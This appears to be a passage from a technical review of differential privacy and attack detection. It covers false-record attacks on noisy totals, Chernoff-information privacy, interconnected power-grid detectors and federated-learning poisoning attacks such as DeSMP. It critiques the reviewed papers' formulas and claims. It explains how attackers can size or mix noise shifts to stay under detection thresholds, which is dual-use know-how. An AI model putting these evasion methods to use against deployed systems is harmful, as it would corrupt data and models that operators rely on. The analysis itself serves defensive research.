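The cap on the detection rate rises quickly with the number of false records. With k false records and δ = 0, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). At ε = 0.4 and 2% false alarms, five false records raise the cap to 15%, and ten raise it to 98%. The cap also reaches 98% if one false record stays in the database while the server publishes ten totals with independent noise, because the privacy losses add up.

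A server can also inspect the raw records before it adds noise, and the cap doesn't apply to that inspection. It can reject duplicates and impossible values. But if someone whose true value is 0.3 submits 1, the record looks the same as an honest one from someone whose true value is 1.

### Thresholds for Laplace noise

The cap gives only a maximum. *A Statistical Threshold for Adversarial Classification in Laplace Mechanisms*, also by Ünsal and Önen, works out how often a specific test detects a false record of a given size. The defender subtracts the honest total from the published one. The remainder is Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε, centred on zero if there is no attack and on v if the attacker has added a value v.

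If v is positive, the best test raises an alarm when the remainder exceeds a threshold k. For a false-alarm rate α below one half, their derivation gives

k = (Δ/ε) · ln( 1/(2α) ).

As long as v is no larger than k, it follows that

detection rate = α · e^(εv/Δ).

With Δ = 1, ε = 0.4 and α = 2%, the threshold is 8.05. A false record that adds 1 has a detection rate of 2.98%, exactly the maximum that DP allows. If the server doesn't limit the submitted values, the attacker can add about 4 before the detection rate reaches 10%, and 8.05 before it reaches 50%.

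The paper's theorem swaps the ranges of α for its two formulas for k, although the accompanying derivation gives the correct ranges. A defender who applied the theorem as written, aiming for a 2% false alarm rate, would set the threshold at 1.68 and get a 26% rate instead.

Ünsal and Önen plot detection against false alarms for four values of ε. At ε = 0.015, the test is hardly better than guessing. At ε = 3, it is much more accurate, but privacy is weak. For a false record that adds exactly Δ, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, the formula gives a detection rate of 2.03% at ε = 0.015 and 40% at ε = 3. They also consider an attack that widens the noise by a factor θ, although an attacker who adds a fixed value can't change the width of the server's noise.

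A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker wants a higher or lower total needs a threshold on each side of the honest total. Both thresholds must be 9.78 away from it to keep false alarms at 2%. The defender then detects a false record that adds 1 only 2.16% of the time.

For this two-sided test, Ünsal and Önen also give a range of shifts that the defender will supposedly detect. When the width of the noise doesn't change, the range runs from −(Δ/ε)·ln(1/(αp)) to +(Δ/ε)·ln(1/(αp)), where p is the detection rate. This range includes zero, which means no attack. The proof also assumes that each threshold accounts for half of the detections, which is true only when there is no shift. The defender therefore can't use the range to decide which attacks are detectable.

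### Thresholds for Gaussian noise

For the Gaussian mechanism, Ünsal and Önen show that an attacker can keep the detection rate at or below p if

v ≤ [ Q⁻¹(α) − Q⁻¹(p) ] · σ.

Here Q⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. Their theorem misstates the formula for σ, using half the logarithm of 1.25/δ instead of the square root of that logarithm, but the paper defines the mechanism correctly earlier.

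The table compares the two mechanisms for ε = 0.4, a sensitivity of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The Gaussian column uses δ = 0.00001, which makes σ about 12.1.

| Detection rate | Added value, Laplace noise | Added value, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 98% | 16.1 | 49.8 |

The Gaussian mechanism again hides larger false values because it adds more noise. A false record that adds 1 to the total is detected only 2.4% of the time, which is below the cap. If the server enforces the sensitivity, only the first row is close to what one record can do. The other rows require an unchecked value or several false records.

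*Calibrating the Attack to Sensitivity in Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ünsal and Önen, 2022) combines the Laplace and Gaussian results and plots the Gaussian test for ε from 0.01 to 3. Detection again improves as ε or the size of the attack grows. The paper sets δ to ε/20, which is very large by normal standards. At ε = 0.4, δ is 2%, and a mechanism that published each person's full record with a probability of 2% would meet that guarantee. The standard formula for σ also does not guarantee privacy for the curves with ε of 1 or above.

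### A limit borrowed from lossy compression

An attacker can also make the false value random, so that it changes the spread of the data instead of the average. Ünsal and Önen study this case with rate–distortion theory, which describes lossy compression. It gives the minimum information a compressed file must retain about the original to keep the average error, or distortion, below a chosen limit. For a normally distributed value with variance σ² and an allowed squared error D, this minimum is ½ ln(σ²/D).

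In their version, the database before the attack takes the place of the original file, and the database after the attack takes the place of the compressed one. The sensitivity replaces the allowed distortion. The "privacy-distortion function" is then the least mutual information between the two databases, where mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other. Their formula for n independent, normally distributed records is

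P(Δ) = ½ ln( f_n · (1 + σ₁²σ₂²…σ_n²/Δ²) ),

where σ_i² is the variance of record i and f_n is a constant that depends on n. The name comes from earlier work in which the function gave the smallest ε possible for a permitted distortion between the data and the output.

Ünsal and Önen then suppose that the attacker adds a normally distributed value to the last record. They calculate a lower and an upper limit on the mutual information, and combine them into a limit on the variance σ_a² of the added value:

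σ_a² ≤ [ 1/(2πe)^(n−1) ] · Δ² / (1 − Δ²/σ_n²).

They present this as the most variance an attacker can add without being detected. But this variance limit shrinks about 17-fold with each extra record. If Δ is 1 and the last record has a standard deviation of 2, the attacker's standard deviation could be at most 0.016 in a database of four people and 0.000003 in a database of ten. The cap on detection, by contrast, doesn't depend on the number of records.

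The derivation's upper limit is wrong. The databases before and after the attack share n − 1 records. When records can take any value on a continuous scale, a single shared record makes the mutual information between the databases infinite, because it reveals infinitely many decimal places. So no finite upper limit can hold for a database of two or more records.

The formula also doesn't measure the effect of privacy, because the limit would be the same at any privacy setting. Ünsal and Önen write Δ² as σ²ε²/(2 ln(1.25/δ)), but σ changes with ε so that this expression always equals Δ².

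When the noise has standard deviation σ = 12.1, a random false value with a standard deviation of 1 raises the variance of the published total by 0.7%. By Stein's lemma, a defender who wants a false-alarm rate of one in a million would need more than a million published totals to detect it reliably. The server would use up any reasonable privacy budget long before publishing that many.

### Chernoff information as a measure of privacy

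KL divergence describes how fast one type of error falls when the defender holds the other fixed. A defender might instead care about the average of the two, weighted by how likely an attack is. Over n independent totals, the lowest possible average error falls roughly as e^(−nC), where C is the Chernoff information:

C(f0, f1) = max over a between 0 and 1 of −ln ∫ f0(y)^a f1(y)^(1−a) dy.

Unlike KL divergence, C is the same whichever distribution comes first. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by v, the maximum is at a = ½, and C is v²/(8σ²). The KL divergence is v²/(2σ²), four times as large.

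For the Gaussian mechanism above, a false record that adds 1 to the total gives a C of about 0.0009. If an attack is as likely as not, the best possible test on one total is wrong 48.4% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The defender would need about 3,200 totals to reduce the average error to 1%.

Ünsal and Önen define a privacy guarantee, Chernoff DP, that limits C for any two databases that differ in one record. In 2022 they set the limit at e^ε. That limit is too loose, because e^ε is at least 1 even when ε is close to zero. With Gaussian noise, a C of 1 would let an observer tell the two databases apart about 92% of the time. In *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification* (2024), they lowered the limit to ε and showed that the limits add up over several independent releases, as they do for ordinary DP.

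Chernoff DP is a weaker guarantee than one based on KL divergence, although their 2022 papers describe it as stronger. Chernoff information (C) is never larger than KL divergence, so a mechanism that keeps KL below a limit also keeps C below it, but the reverse isn't always true. For Gaussian noise, a given limit on C requires half as much noise as the same limit on KL.

This also affects how to read their numerical comparisons:

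- For Laplace noise in 2021, they compared KL divergence with the limit e^ε. An attack four times the sensitivity exceeded the limit at moderate ε, between about 0.8 and 1.9 according to their formula.
- For Gaussian noise in 2022, KL divergence stayed within e^ε only at small ε when the attack was two or four times the sensitivity. Chernoff information was lower.
- For Laplace noise in 2024, they used the limit ε and attacks of up to three times the sensitivity. In the largest case, both measures exceeded the limit, but Chernoff information stayed within it at small ε.

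Ünsal and Önen conclude that Chernoff information performs better, but the lower figures come from the definition and don't mean more privacy or a better detector. DP's guarantee doesn't cover attacks larger than the sensitivity, so it is no surprise that they exceed a limit meant for one record.

The 2024 formula for Laplace noise also overstates C when the two distributions have equal width, because it has b where it should have 2b. For an attack three times the sensitivity at ε = 1, the formula gives 1.61, but the correct value is 0.58, well within the limit.

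In the same paper, Ünsal and Önen look for the largest Chernoff information C that ε-DP allows. They find no exact formula, only an upper bound, which is 0.77 at ε = 0.4. A method they use for KL divergence, in which the ratio of the two probabilities is always either e^ε or e^(−ε), gives the exact maximum as ln cosh(ε/2), or about 0.02 at ε = 0.4. This is below ε for every positive ε, so ordinary DP always implies Chernoff DP, without the paper's extra conditions.

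In a July 2025 talk, *Chernoff information as a privacy constraint for adversarial classification and membership advantage*, Ünsal (2025) extended the measure to membership inference.

### Trade-offs without a game

Giraldo and colleagues fix how much risk the attacker will take and look for the most damaging distribution. Ünsal and Önen start with a simple attack that adds one value, and calculate how detection depends on the size of that value, the privacy parameter and the false-alarm rate. They object that Giraldo and colleagues' optimisation leaves out the privacy parameter. The parameter doesn't appear in the constraint, but it affects the result through the clean distribution f0.

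They also argue that Giraldo and colleagues use the KL divergence in the wrong order for Laplace noise. The order matters for the reweighted attack, but not for a false record that only shifts the noise, because both orders then give the same divergence. Their own separate formula for a downward shift is wrong. It gives a divergence of about 1 for a negligible shift, when the answer should be close to zero.

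These papers provide thresholds and trade-offs, but none solves a game in which the attacker and defender choose strategies in response to each other. If the defender knows that the attacker wants a higher total, little strategy is involved, because an alarm on high totals is the best test whatever the size of the false value.

The problem becomes a real game when the attacker can choose the direction of the attack. Suppose the attacker wants to move a total with Laplace noise by the full sensitivity, in either direction, without being detected. The defender can't do better than a two-sided test with equal thresholds, and the attacker can't do better than choosing the direction by a coin toss. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, with a detection rate of α·cosh(ε) when the false-alarm rate α is small. At ε = 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the test detects 2.16% of attacks.

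## Linked control systems: when more privacy need not weaken detection

On the freeway and in the electricity market, one operator received every reading, and privacy noise made false data harder to detect. Large power grids often have several operators, each running its own part, or subsystem, and knowing little about the others. Disturbances spread between subsystems, so an operator needs its neighbours' data to distinguish an attack from an ordinary disturbance that started in a neighbouring subsystem. *On a Security vs Privacy Trade-off in Interconnected Dynamical Systems* (Katewa, Anguluri and Pasqualetti, 2020) shows that attacks on such systems are sometimes easier to detect when the neighbours share less.

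### Detecting an attack with a neighbour's readings

In their model, the state of subsystem 1, such as the angles and speeds of its generators, changes at each step according to

x₁(k+1) = A₁x₁(k) + B₁x₋₁(k) + a₁(k) + w₁(k).

The first term is the effect of the subsystem's own state and the second is the effect of its neighbours. The third, a₁, is the attack, and w₁ is random disturbance. The operator knows A₁ and B₁ but not the neighbours' states, so an unexpected surge could come from either a₁ or B₁x₋₁.

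To help, each neighbour i sends

ỹᵢ(k) = Sᵢyᵢ(k) + rᵢ(k).

Here yᵢ is the neighbour's full set of measurements, the matrix Sᵢ selects which of them to share, and rᵢ is Gaussian noise added for privacy. The neighbour also discloses Sᵢ and the noise covariance, which describes the noise's size and any correlations.

The operator collects data over several steps, estimates the neighbours' influence and subtracts it from the local measurements. If the neighbours withhold some measurements, the operator can't estimate part of that influence and must discard every combination of local measurements that the unknown part affects.

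This can also discard the attack. In one small example, a neighbour's two states affect the first and second states of subsystem 1 respectively, and the attacker also changes subsystem 1's first state. If the neighbour shares only its first state, the attack remains visible. If it shares only its second, the operator has to discard the only measurement that contains the attack.

### Privacy as a neighbour's estimation error

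Katewa and colleagues measure privacy by how badly a neighbour estimates the hidden state from the shared data. Suppose a subsystem measures two states, each with an error variance of 1, and adds privacy noise of variance 1 to both measurements. A neighbour's estimate of each state then has an error variance of 2. If the subsystem instead shares only the first measurement, with privacy noise of variance α, the error variance for the first state is 1 + α, and the neighbour learns nothing about the second. This second arrangement counts as more private if α is at least 1. If α is smaller, it hides the second state better but the first state worse, so the measure doesn't rank the two arrangements.

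This privacy measure differs from differential privacy, which limits what any observer can learn from the output, whatever method they use and whatever else they know. The measure applies to one method of estimation and assumes that the neighbour has no other information. It even leaves out the neighbour's own measurements, which also depend on the hidden state, because an unknown attack may have distorted them.

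### The detector

If there is no attack, the numbers left after the subtraction follow a normal distribution centred on zero. An attack moves the centre, but the operator doesn't know in which direction or how far. The likelihood ratio test requires a specific attack distribution, so Katewa and colleagues use a generalised version, which uses the attack that best fits the data. It amounts to a chi-squared test, which transforms the numbers to remove correlations and give them equal variance, sums their squares, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold τ.

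Two quantities determine how well the test works. The first, q, is the number of independent observations in which an attack could appear. The other, λ, is the signal-to-noise ratio, or the squared size of the attack relative to the noise. If Q_q(τ; λ) is the probability that a chi-squared variable with q degrees of freedom and noncentrality λ exceeds τ, then

false-alarm rate = Q_q(τ; 0) and detection rate = Q_q(τ; λ).

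The operator sets τ to achieve the chosen false-alarm rate. At that rate, detection improves as λ rises and gets worse as q rises.

### Adding noise

If the neighbours keep sharing the same measurements and only add more noise, q stays the same and λ falls, so detection gets worse. For example, with q = 6 and 5% false alarms, reducing λ from 20 to 10 lowers the detection rate from 94% to 64%.

Katewa and colleagues call this a strict trade-off, but their proof shows only that more privacy can't improve detection. Detection can stay the same, for instance when the noise doesn't reach the measurements in which the attack appears. *Security Versus Privacy* (Farokhi and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2020) similarly finds that more privacy means less security, using Fisher information to measure privacy and KL divergence to measure security.

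### Sharing fewer measurements

If the neighbours also withhold measurements, both q and λ can fall. A lower λ makes detection worse, but a lower q makes it better, so detection can improve or worsen overall.

Katewa and colleagues illustrate this with a standard test model of a power network, which has ten generators in three subsystems. The operator of the first subsystem checks three time steps at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the results of their formula with λ set to 20 in every case.

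| What the neighbours share | q | Threshold τ | Detection rate at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measurements, no added noise | 18 | 28.9 | 80% |
| One neighbour withholds one generator and adds noise to the rest | 12 | 21.0 | 87% |
| Both neighbours do this | 6 | 12.6 | 94% |

In practice, the more private arrangements usually reduce λ too. If full sharing gives a λ of 20, the most private arrangement still detects more attacks as long as its λ stays above about 13.5, so it can lose nearly a third of the signal-to-noise ratio before detection suffers. Katewa and colleagues map which arrangement is better for each pair of λ values, but they don't estimate how often less sharing would improve detection of a realistic attack. In their example, they also draw the electrical reactances between generators from a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes about half of them negative. Ordinary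 transmission lines have positive reactance, so the example illustrates the mathematics better than it represents a real grid.

The improvement comes from a weakness of the chi-squared test: extra observations add noise to the sum even when they add no extra signal, as is the case for 12 of the 18 here. Without an attack, the sum of 18 squares has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 6, while the sum of six squares has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. An attack with λ = 20 raises either mean by 20, which is easier to detect when the standard deviation is smaller.

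An operator who knew the exact form of the attack could avoid this problem by using the ordinary likelihood ratio test, which gives no weight to irrelevant observations and would detect this attack 99.8% of the time for any q. Sharing less could then never improve detection. Even an operator who doesn't know the attack could reproduce the more private arrangement exactly by discarding some of the full data and adding noise. The full data are therefore never less useful in principle, but this operator doesn't know which part to discard.

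### When the detector doesn't know the noise

The operator in this model knows the covariance of the neighbours' noise. *Privacy and Security Trade-off in Interconnected Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also considers the case where the operator does not know it.

Wang and colleagues study covert attacks, in which the attacker changes a subsystem's control commands and then subtracts the effects from its sensor readings, so the subsystem's own detector finds nothing unusual. But the attack physically disturbs neighbouring subsystems, which can detect a mismatch between the disturbance and the state the subsystem reports. Each subsystem therefore sends its neighbours an estimate of its state, with added noise to protect it from eavesdroppers. They measure privacy by the mutual information between the true states and the messages, where less mutual information means more privacy.

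If the neighbours know the noise covariance, they can adjust the test to keep the false-alarm rate unchanged. More noise then lowers the detection rate or leaves it the same. The exception doesn't arise here because each subsystem always sends its whole estimate, so the number of observations never changes.

If they don't know the covariance, they may keep using a test designed for data without privacy noise. Untampered data then look too variable, and false alarms increase. For a test on six measurements with an intended false-alarm rate of 5%, noise that doubles the variance of each measurement raises the actual rate to 39%.

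Wang and colleagues solve this problem by estimating the covariance from earlier data. The resulting test has a constant false-alarm rate however large the noise is, but its detection rate still falls as the noise grows. They remark at one point that the signal-to-noise ratio rises with the noise, but the proof they cite shows the opposite. The earlier data must be free of attacks. If the attacker was already active when those data were collected, the operator may mistake the attack for noise and set the test too loosely.

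They test both cases in a simulation of four pendulums connected by springs and find the expected trade-offs. However, the intended false-alarm rate is 25% and the system takes a reading every hundredth of a second, so one detector would produce about 25 false alarms per second, far too many for practical use.

### Designing noise around a false-alarm limit

An operator may want to keep an existing detector unchanged. In *Privacy-Preserving Anomaly Detection in Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Hayati, van de Wouw and Murguia (2022) design the noise to suit the detector. A plant sends its measurements and control inputs to a remote station, which runs a chi-squared test with a fixed threshold. The noise is meant to hide one quantity from both the station and eavesdroppers.

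The designer chooses how far the false-alarm rate may rise. (The paper calls this increase ε, but it has nothing to do with the privacy loss ε.) To stay within the limit, the covariance of the residuals may grow by at most a factor of

β = (threshold for the old rate) / (threshold for the new rate).

For a single reading, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 10% to 20% gives β = 2.71/1.64 ≈ 1.65, so the privacy noise can increase the residual's variance by up to 65%. Within this limit, a convex optimisation finds the noise that reveals the least about the hidden quantity. The noise can be correlated over time, which matters because an eavesdropper can combine many readings to estimate a slowly changing state.

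Hayati and colleagues apply the method to a simulated chemical reactor, hiding the product's concentration over 60 time steps. The data reveal less when the researchers allow more false alarms.

If the alarm threshold is unchanged, privacy noise makes the detector raise more alarms of every kind, including alarms for small faults. In the single-reading example, a fault that shifts the residual by one of its original standard deviations triggers an alarm 26% of the time without the noise and 33% of the time with it. If the operator resets the threshold to bring false alarms back to 10%, the detection rate falls to 20%. Hayati and colleagues find the same pattern when they compare detection rates at equal false-alarm rates. The gain that Katewa and colleagues found is different because it holds at a fixed false-alarm rate.

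### Does the exception apply to differential privacy?

*Privacy in Feedback* (Hale, Jones and Leahy, 2017) describes a linked control system in which each agent adds DP noise to its own state before sending it to a cloud computer, which calculates control commands for all the agents. If the agents keep sending the same quantities, a smaller ε only adds noise, so the exception, in which more privacy doesn't weaken detection, can't occur.

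More privacy need not weaken detection if the linked systems also send fewer measurements. Katewa and colleagues write that this isn't possible in the differential privacy framework, but differential privacy doesn't require a particular number of measurements. Sending fewer can reduce the noise on each, because one person's data then affect fewer outputs.

Suppose a chi-squared test checks 18 published numbers directly. One person can change each of them by the same amount, and nearly all the noise comes from the Gaussian mechanism. If the organisation publishes only six of the numbers and halves ε, the noise variance on each rises by a third. For an attack that affects only those six, λ falls from 20 to 15 but the detection rate rises from 80% to 84%, so privacy and detection both improve. If the attack affects all 18 numbers equally, however, λ falls to 5 and the detection rate drops to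 34%.

The DP cap on detection still applies to an attack no larger than the effect of one person's data, and the cap tightens as ε falls. A chi-squared test can improve only if it was performing below that cap.

The other two results depend on choices that DP makes unnecessary or rules out. DP doesn't rely on keeping the noise scale secret, so the operator has no reason to hide the covariance from the detector, which would cause extra false alarms. An operator using DP also can't reduce the noise just to protect an old threshold. At ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.00001, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 12 times the sensitivity, so the residual would already need a standard deviation of at least 15 times the sensitivity to stay within the 65% limit. Otherwise, the operator has to change the threshold, the privacy level or the published quantities.

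### Attacks that stay the same when the noise changes

None of these papers models an attacker who adapts to the privacy noise. Katewa and colleagues assume a fixed but unknown attack signal, and Hayati and colleagues study fixed faults. Wang and colleagues' covert attacker needs knowledge of the control system but doesn't use the privacy noise to hide the attack. These results show how noise affects the detection of a given attack, not how much damage an attacker could do by exploiting the noise. Where privacy noise dominates, an adaptive attacker could scale up the attack with the noise and keep λ the same.

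An adaptive attacker could also exploit this exception. Detection can improve only if q falls, and whenever q falls, some attacks that used to affect the data no longer do. The neighbours exchange details of which measurements they share, and an attacker who learned these details could work out which attacks have become invisible. An attacker who also controlled the right equipment could make such an attack arbitrarily large without increasing the chance that this test raises an alarm.

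## Federated learning: shifted noise that lowers a classifier's accuracy

In federated learning, the attacker aims to reduce the accuracy of a model with thousands or millions of parameters. *DeSMP* (Hossain, Islam and colleagues, 2021) adapted the 2020 attack to this setting by shifting the privacy noise on every parameter.

### Where the noise enters

In each round of training, the server sends the current global model to a sample of clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update Δw, which is the trained model minus the one it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the global model. The raw data never leave the clients, but an update can still reveal whether a particular record was in the training data.

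Differential privacy adds two steps. The first is clipping, which limits the length of each update to a maximum S:

clip(Δw) = Δw / max(1, ‖Δw‖/S),

where ‖Δw‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If S is 2, an update of length 5 shrinks to 40% of its size. One client can then change the sum of the updates by at most S, so S serves as the sensitivity. Hossain and colleagues set it to the median length of the unclipped updates.

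The second step adds Gaussian noise to every parameter. In DeSMP, this happens once, after the server has added up the k clipped updates:

new model = old model + (1/k) · [ clip(Δw₁) + … + clip(Δw_k) + noise ].

Under local differential privacy (LDP), each client adds its own noise, so the sum contains one draw from each of the k clients. With 30 clients and the same noise level per draw, the average contains about 5.5 times as much noise as it would if the sum contained only one draw.

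### The DeSMP attack

The attacker replaces the Gaussian noise with noise that has the same standard deviation, σ on each parameter, but a mean higher by √(2γ)·σ. This is the same shift as in the worst-case attack on a single noisy total. Hossain and colleagues write the standard deviation as σS but leave S out of the shift, so their divergence equals γ only when S is 1.

They assume the attacker sits on the communication path or acts as the server, can read all the model's parameters, and knows ε. In the experiments, the attacker replaces the noise on the whole sum. If one of 30 clients under LDP shifted its noise by the same amount, the average would move just as far, but the shift would be about 5.5 times smaller relative to the noise in that average.

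The simulation trains a three-layer neural network across 100 clients, 30 of which take part in each round. One task is to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, and the other uses records of household electricity consumption. Hossain and colleagues vary ε from 0.1 to 20 and compare γ = 0.01 with γ = 0.10.

With privacy noise and no attack, the digit classifier reached an accuracy of about 0.95 after 30 rounds. The attack lowered it, and γ = 0.10 did far more damage than γ = 0.01. In a small sample of images classified under the stronger attack, the model mistook a 4 for a 7 and got the others right. Hossain and colleagues give exact figures only for the electricity data:

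| Privacy loss ε | Test loss, γ = 0.01 | Test loss, γ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.01 | more than 0.20 |

Halving ε doubles the shift, as before, so the extra loss should roughly quadruple if it grows with the square of the shift. In the table, the increase from γ = 0.01 to γ = 0.10 is a little over three times as large at ε = 4 as at ε = 8, which is fairly close to fourfold.

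The damage can build up because the shift has the same direction in every round. At γ = 0.10, the shift in one round is 0.45σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest noise. Over 30 rounds, the shifts add up to 13.4σ, while the sum of 30 independent draws of honest noise has a standard deviation of only 5.5σ. Honest clients' next updates partly correct the error by pushing the model back towards a better fit.

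### Small in one parameter, obvious across ten thousand

Hossain and colleagues argue that the attack is stealthy because the false noise looks statistically like the honest noise, but they did not test it against any detector. Their stealth budget γ limits the KL divergence for a single parameter. If an update has d parameters with independent noise, the divergences add up to a joint divergence of up to dγ.

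Even a small network has a large d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a fully connected first layer of 13 neurons has more than 10,000 weights. With γ = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the joint divergence is 100. Pinsker's inequality keeps the detection rate within 7 percentage points of the false-alarm rate for one parameter, but it gives no useful limit for the whole update.

A server can detect the attack by averaging all the parameters in an update. The attack moves this average by √(2γ)·σ, while the average of the honest noise has a standard error of only σ/√d. The average therefore stands out by

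√(2γd) standard errors,

or about 14 for γ = 0.01 and d = 10,000. An alarm at five standard errors would catch practically every attack, with about one false alarm in 3.5 million updates.

The server can run this test without access to the honest update. Clipping limits the update's length to S, so the average of its d parameters can't exceed S/√d. If the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of S, honest training can move the average by at most one standard error. In DeSMP, which adds the noise to the sum, an honest server can check more directly by subtracting the clean sum from the noisy one. An attacker who controls the server can skip the test.

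An attacker could avoid this test by raising half of the parameters and lowering the other half. The average then looks normal, but the joint divergence is still dγ. A defender who doesn't know which parameters went up can instead check the squared length of the update. Under honest noise, this has a standard deviation of σ²√(2d). The attack increases it by 2γdσ² on average, or γ√(2d) standard deviations.

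| γ per parameter | Shift in each parameter | Average of 10,000 parameters | Squared length of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14σ | 14 standard errors | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 0.10 | 0.45σ | 45 standard errors | 14 standard deviations |
| 1 | 1.41σ | 141 standard errors | 141 standard deviations |

The mixed version of the weaker attack could therefore pass a length test on one update, but the stronger one could not. To keep the divergence of the whole update at 0.01, the attacker would have to reduce the shift in each parameter to 0.0014σ, a hundredth of DeSMP's shift.

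A uniform shift is also a poor way to cause errors. The 2020 attack uses a formula that maximises the mean of a reported number. Hossain and colleagues reuse it to maximise the number of misclassified images, without deriving it again for that goal. The last layer of a digit classifier gives each of the ten digits a score, and the classifier predicts the digit with the highest score. Adding the same amount to every weight and bias in that layer raises all ten scores equally, so the prediction doesn't change, and only shifts in earlier layers can cause mistakes.

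A small shift in the parameters changes the loss by roughly the sum of each parameter's shift multiplied by the slope of the loss in that parameter. If positive and negative slopes are equally common, the effects of a uniform shift mostly cancel. An attacker who can read the model could calculate the slopes and shift each parameter in the direction that raises the loss. At the same joint divergence, this would raise the loss about √d times as much as a uniform shift, where d is the number of parameters, or 100 times as much for 10,000 parameters. DeSMP is therefore easier to detect than its stealth budget implies, and less harmful than an attack with the same divergence could be.

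### An agent that chooses ε

As a defence, Hossain and colleagues let a software agent choose ε by reinforcement learning, a method in which the agent tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The agent observes the model's loss with and without an attack and the current ε. It can raise ε, lower it or leave it unchanged, and it receives

reward = ψ₁·(f_max/f) + ψ₂·(m_max/m) + ψ₃·(1/ε).

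Here f is the loss without an attack, m is the loss under attack, and f_max and m_max are their largest values. The first two terms reward accuracy and the third rewards privacy. The designer sets the weights ψ.

The designer decides how much privacy is worth giving up when setting the weights, which largely determine the ε the agent chooses. In the electricity data with γ = 0.10, the loss under attack is about 0.07 at ε = 8 and 0.20 at ε = 4. If 0.20 is the largest value, the second term falls from 2.86ψ₂ at ε = 8 to ψ₂ at ε = 4, while the third rises from 0.125ψ₃ to 0.25ψ₃. Ignoring the first term, the agent chooses ε = 8 unless ψ₃ is at least 15 times ψ₂.

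The evaluation plots the agent's accumulated reward, which levels off after enough training. This tests whether the agent learns to earn its reward, but not how the damage compares with the damage at a fixed ε or how many attacks the server detects. Hossain and colleagues suggest treating a loss well above the expected value for the chosen ε as a sign of a large attack, but they don't report a detection rate for this rule.

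The agent does not solve a game either, because it learns a good ε against attacks whose strength the designer has chosen. Its choice is at most a best reply to those attacks. In a leader–follower game, the agent would have to anticipate how the attacker would change γ after seeing the new ε. The training does not include an attacker that responds this way, so an attacker may still gain by changing strategy.

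In the 2021 design, the agent chooses ε again in every round, so the total privacy loss depends on all of its choices. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Malicious Clients and Honest-but-Curious Servers* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard composition rule. If m releases satisfy (ε₁, δ) to (ε_m, δ), together they satisfy (ε₁ + … + ε_m, mδ). For a client who takes part in 30 rounds at ε = 0.5, the total ε is 15. If the agent raises ε to 1 for the last 15 rounds, the total is 22.5. More precise accounting gives smaller totals, but the loss still accumulates, and lowering ε later can't make the earlier releases more private.

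If the agent chooses ε using a loss computed from clients' private data, an observer who sees ε change learns something about those data. To prevent this leak, the agent would need to use public data or add noise to the loss as well. The rule above also assumes that the values of ε are fixed in advance, so an operator who lets an agent choose them should at least limit their total and stop training when it reaches that limit.

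### An attack that adjusts its strength

In the 2022 preprint *Adversarial Analysis of the Differentially-Private Federated Learning in Cyber-Physical Critical Infrastructures*, Hossain, Badsha and colleagues moved the attack to LDP, where the attacker controls only some of the clients. They published the final version in 2025 as *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*. Both versions describe the 2020 defence as a Nash equilibrium, but neither solves a game for federated learning.

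The attacker again adds √(2γ)·σ to each parameter, but now changes γ in every round. To do so, they measure the global model's loss on their own validation data and divide it by the average loss in earlier rounds. The result is the loss ratio R. There are three cases:

- If R is far above 1, the model is already getting worse, and the attacker pauses to avoid attention.
- If R is far below 1, the model is learning well, and the attacker increases γ by a fraction ρR.
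- Otherwise, the attacker reduces γ by the same fraction.

The second rule works against its stated purpose because the attacker increases γ least when the attack is having the least effect. With ρ = 0.2, the increase is 10% when the loss is half its earlier average, but only 2% when the loss is a tenth of that average.

The attacker starts with γ close to ε, although they measure different things. Since σ is proportional to 1/ε, the initial shift is proportional to 1/√ε. Halving ε therefore raises the shift by 41%, whereas the shift would double if γ were fixed.

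This attack is also far stronger than DeSMP. Hossain and colleagues list values of γ from 1 to 3, at least ten times the larger value in the 2021 paper. In the tests against detectors, ε is 0.7, so γ starts near 0.7. At that γ, the average of a false update would stand out by 37 standard errors even for a model with 1,000 parameters.

The paper tests three detectors that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022. Norm detection measures how far an update is from the average of the other updates. Accuracy detection compares the updates' performance on validation data. Mix detection rejects an update if either of the other two tests rejects it. None of the three averages the parameters within an update, and the paper does not test DP-BDD, the detector from 2020 that adds up evidence.

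For comparison, Hossain and colleagues used malicious clients that send random parameters. The table gives their main results. The last column shows the accuracy of a detector that accepts every update, assuming accuracy means the share of updates classified correctly.

| Detector and share of malicious clients | Accuracy, random updates | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Accepting every update |
|---|---|---|---|
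| Norm, 30% | 92.2% | 85.4% | 70% |
| Accuracy, 10% | 86.8% | 74.2% | 90% |
| Mix, 10% | 94.6% | 80.8% | 90% |

All three detectors have higher error rates under the adaptive attack than against random updates, by 6.8, 12.6 and 13.8 percentage points. Even against random updates, Accuracy detection makes more errors than accepting every update would. Under the adaptive attack, it misclassifies 25.8% of updates. Only 10% are malicious, so at least 15.8% of all updates must be honest ones that it wrongly rejects.

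The formula for Accuracy detection may explain this. Hossain and colleagues replaced accuracy with loss because forecasting electricity use is not a classification task, but they did not reverse the comparison. As printed, the formula flags an update whose loss is well below the others' and accepts any update with a higher loss. If the code follows the formula, the detector rejects the best updates and accepts the poisoned ones.

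The experiments use only the electricity data, so they measure loss rather than a classifier's accuracy. With Norm detection, the validation loss was higher under the adaptive attack than under random updates or no attack. The damage persists in a larger system if the share of malicious clients stays the same. With γ = 1 and 10% of clients malicious, the attack shifts the average update by 0.14σ per parameter. The honest clients' noise in that average has a standard deviation of 0.18σ with 30 clients, but only 0.018σ with 3,000.

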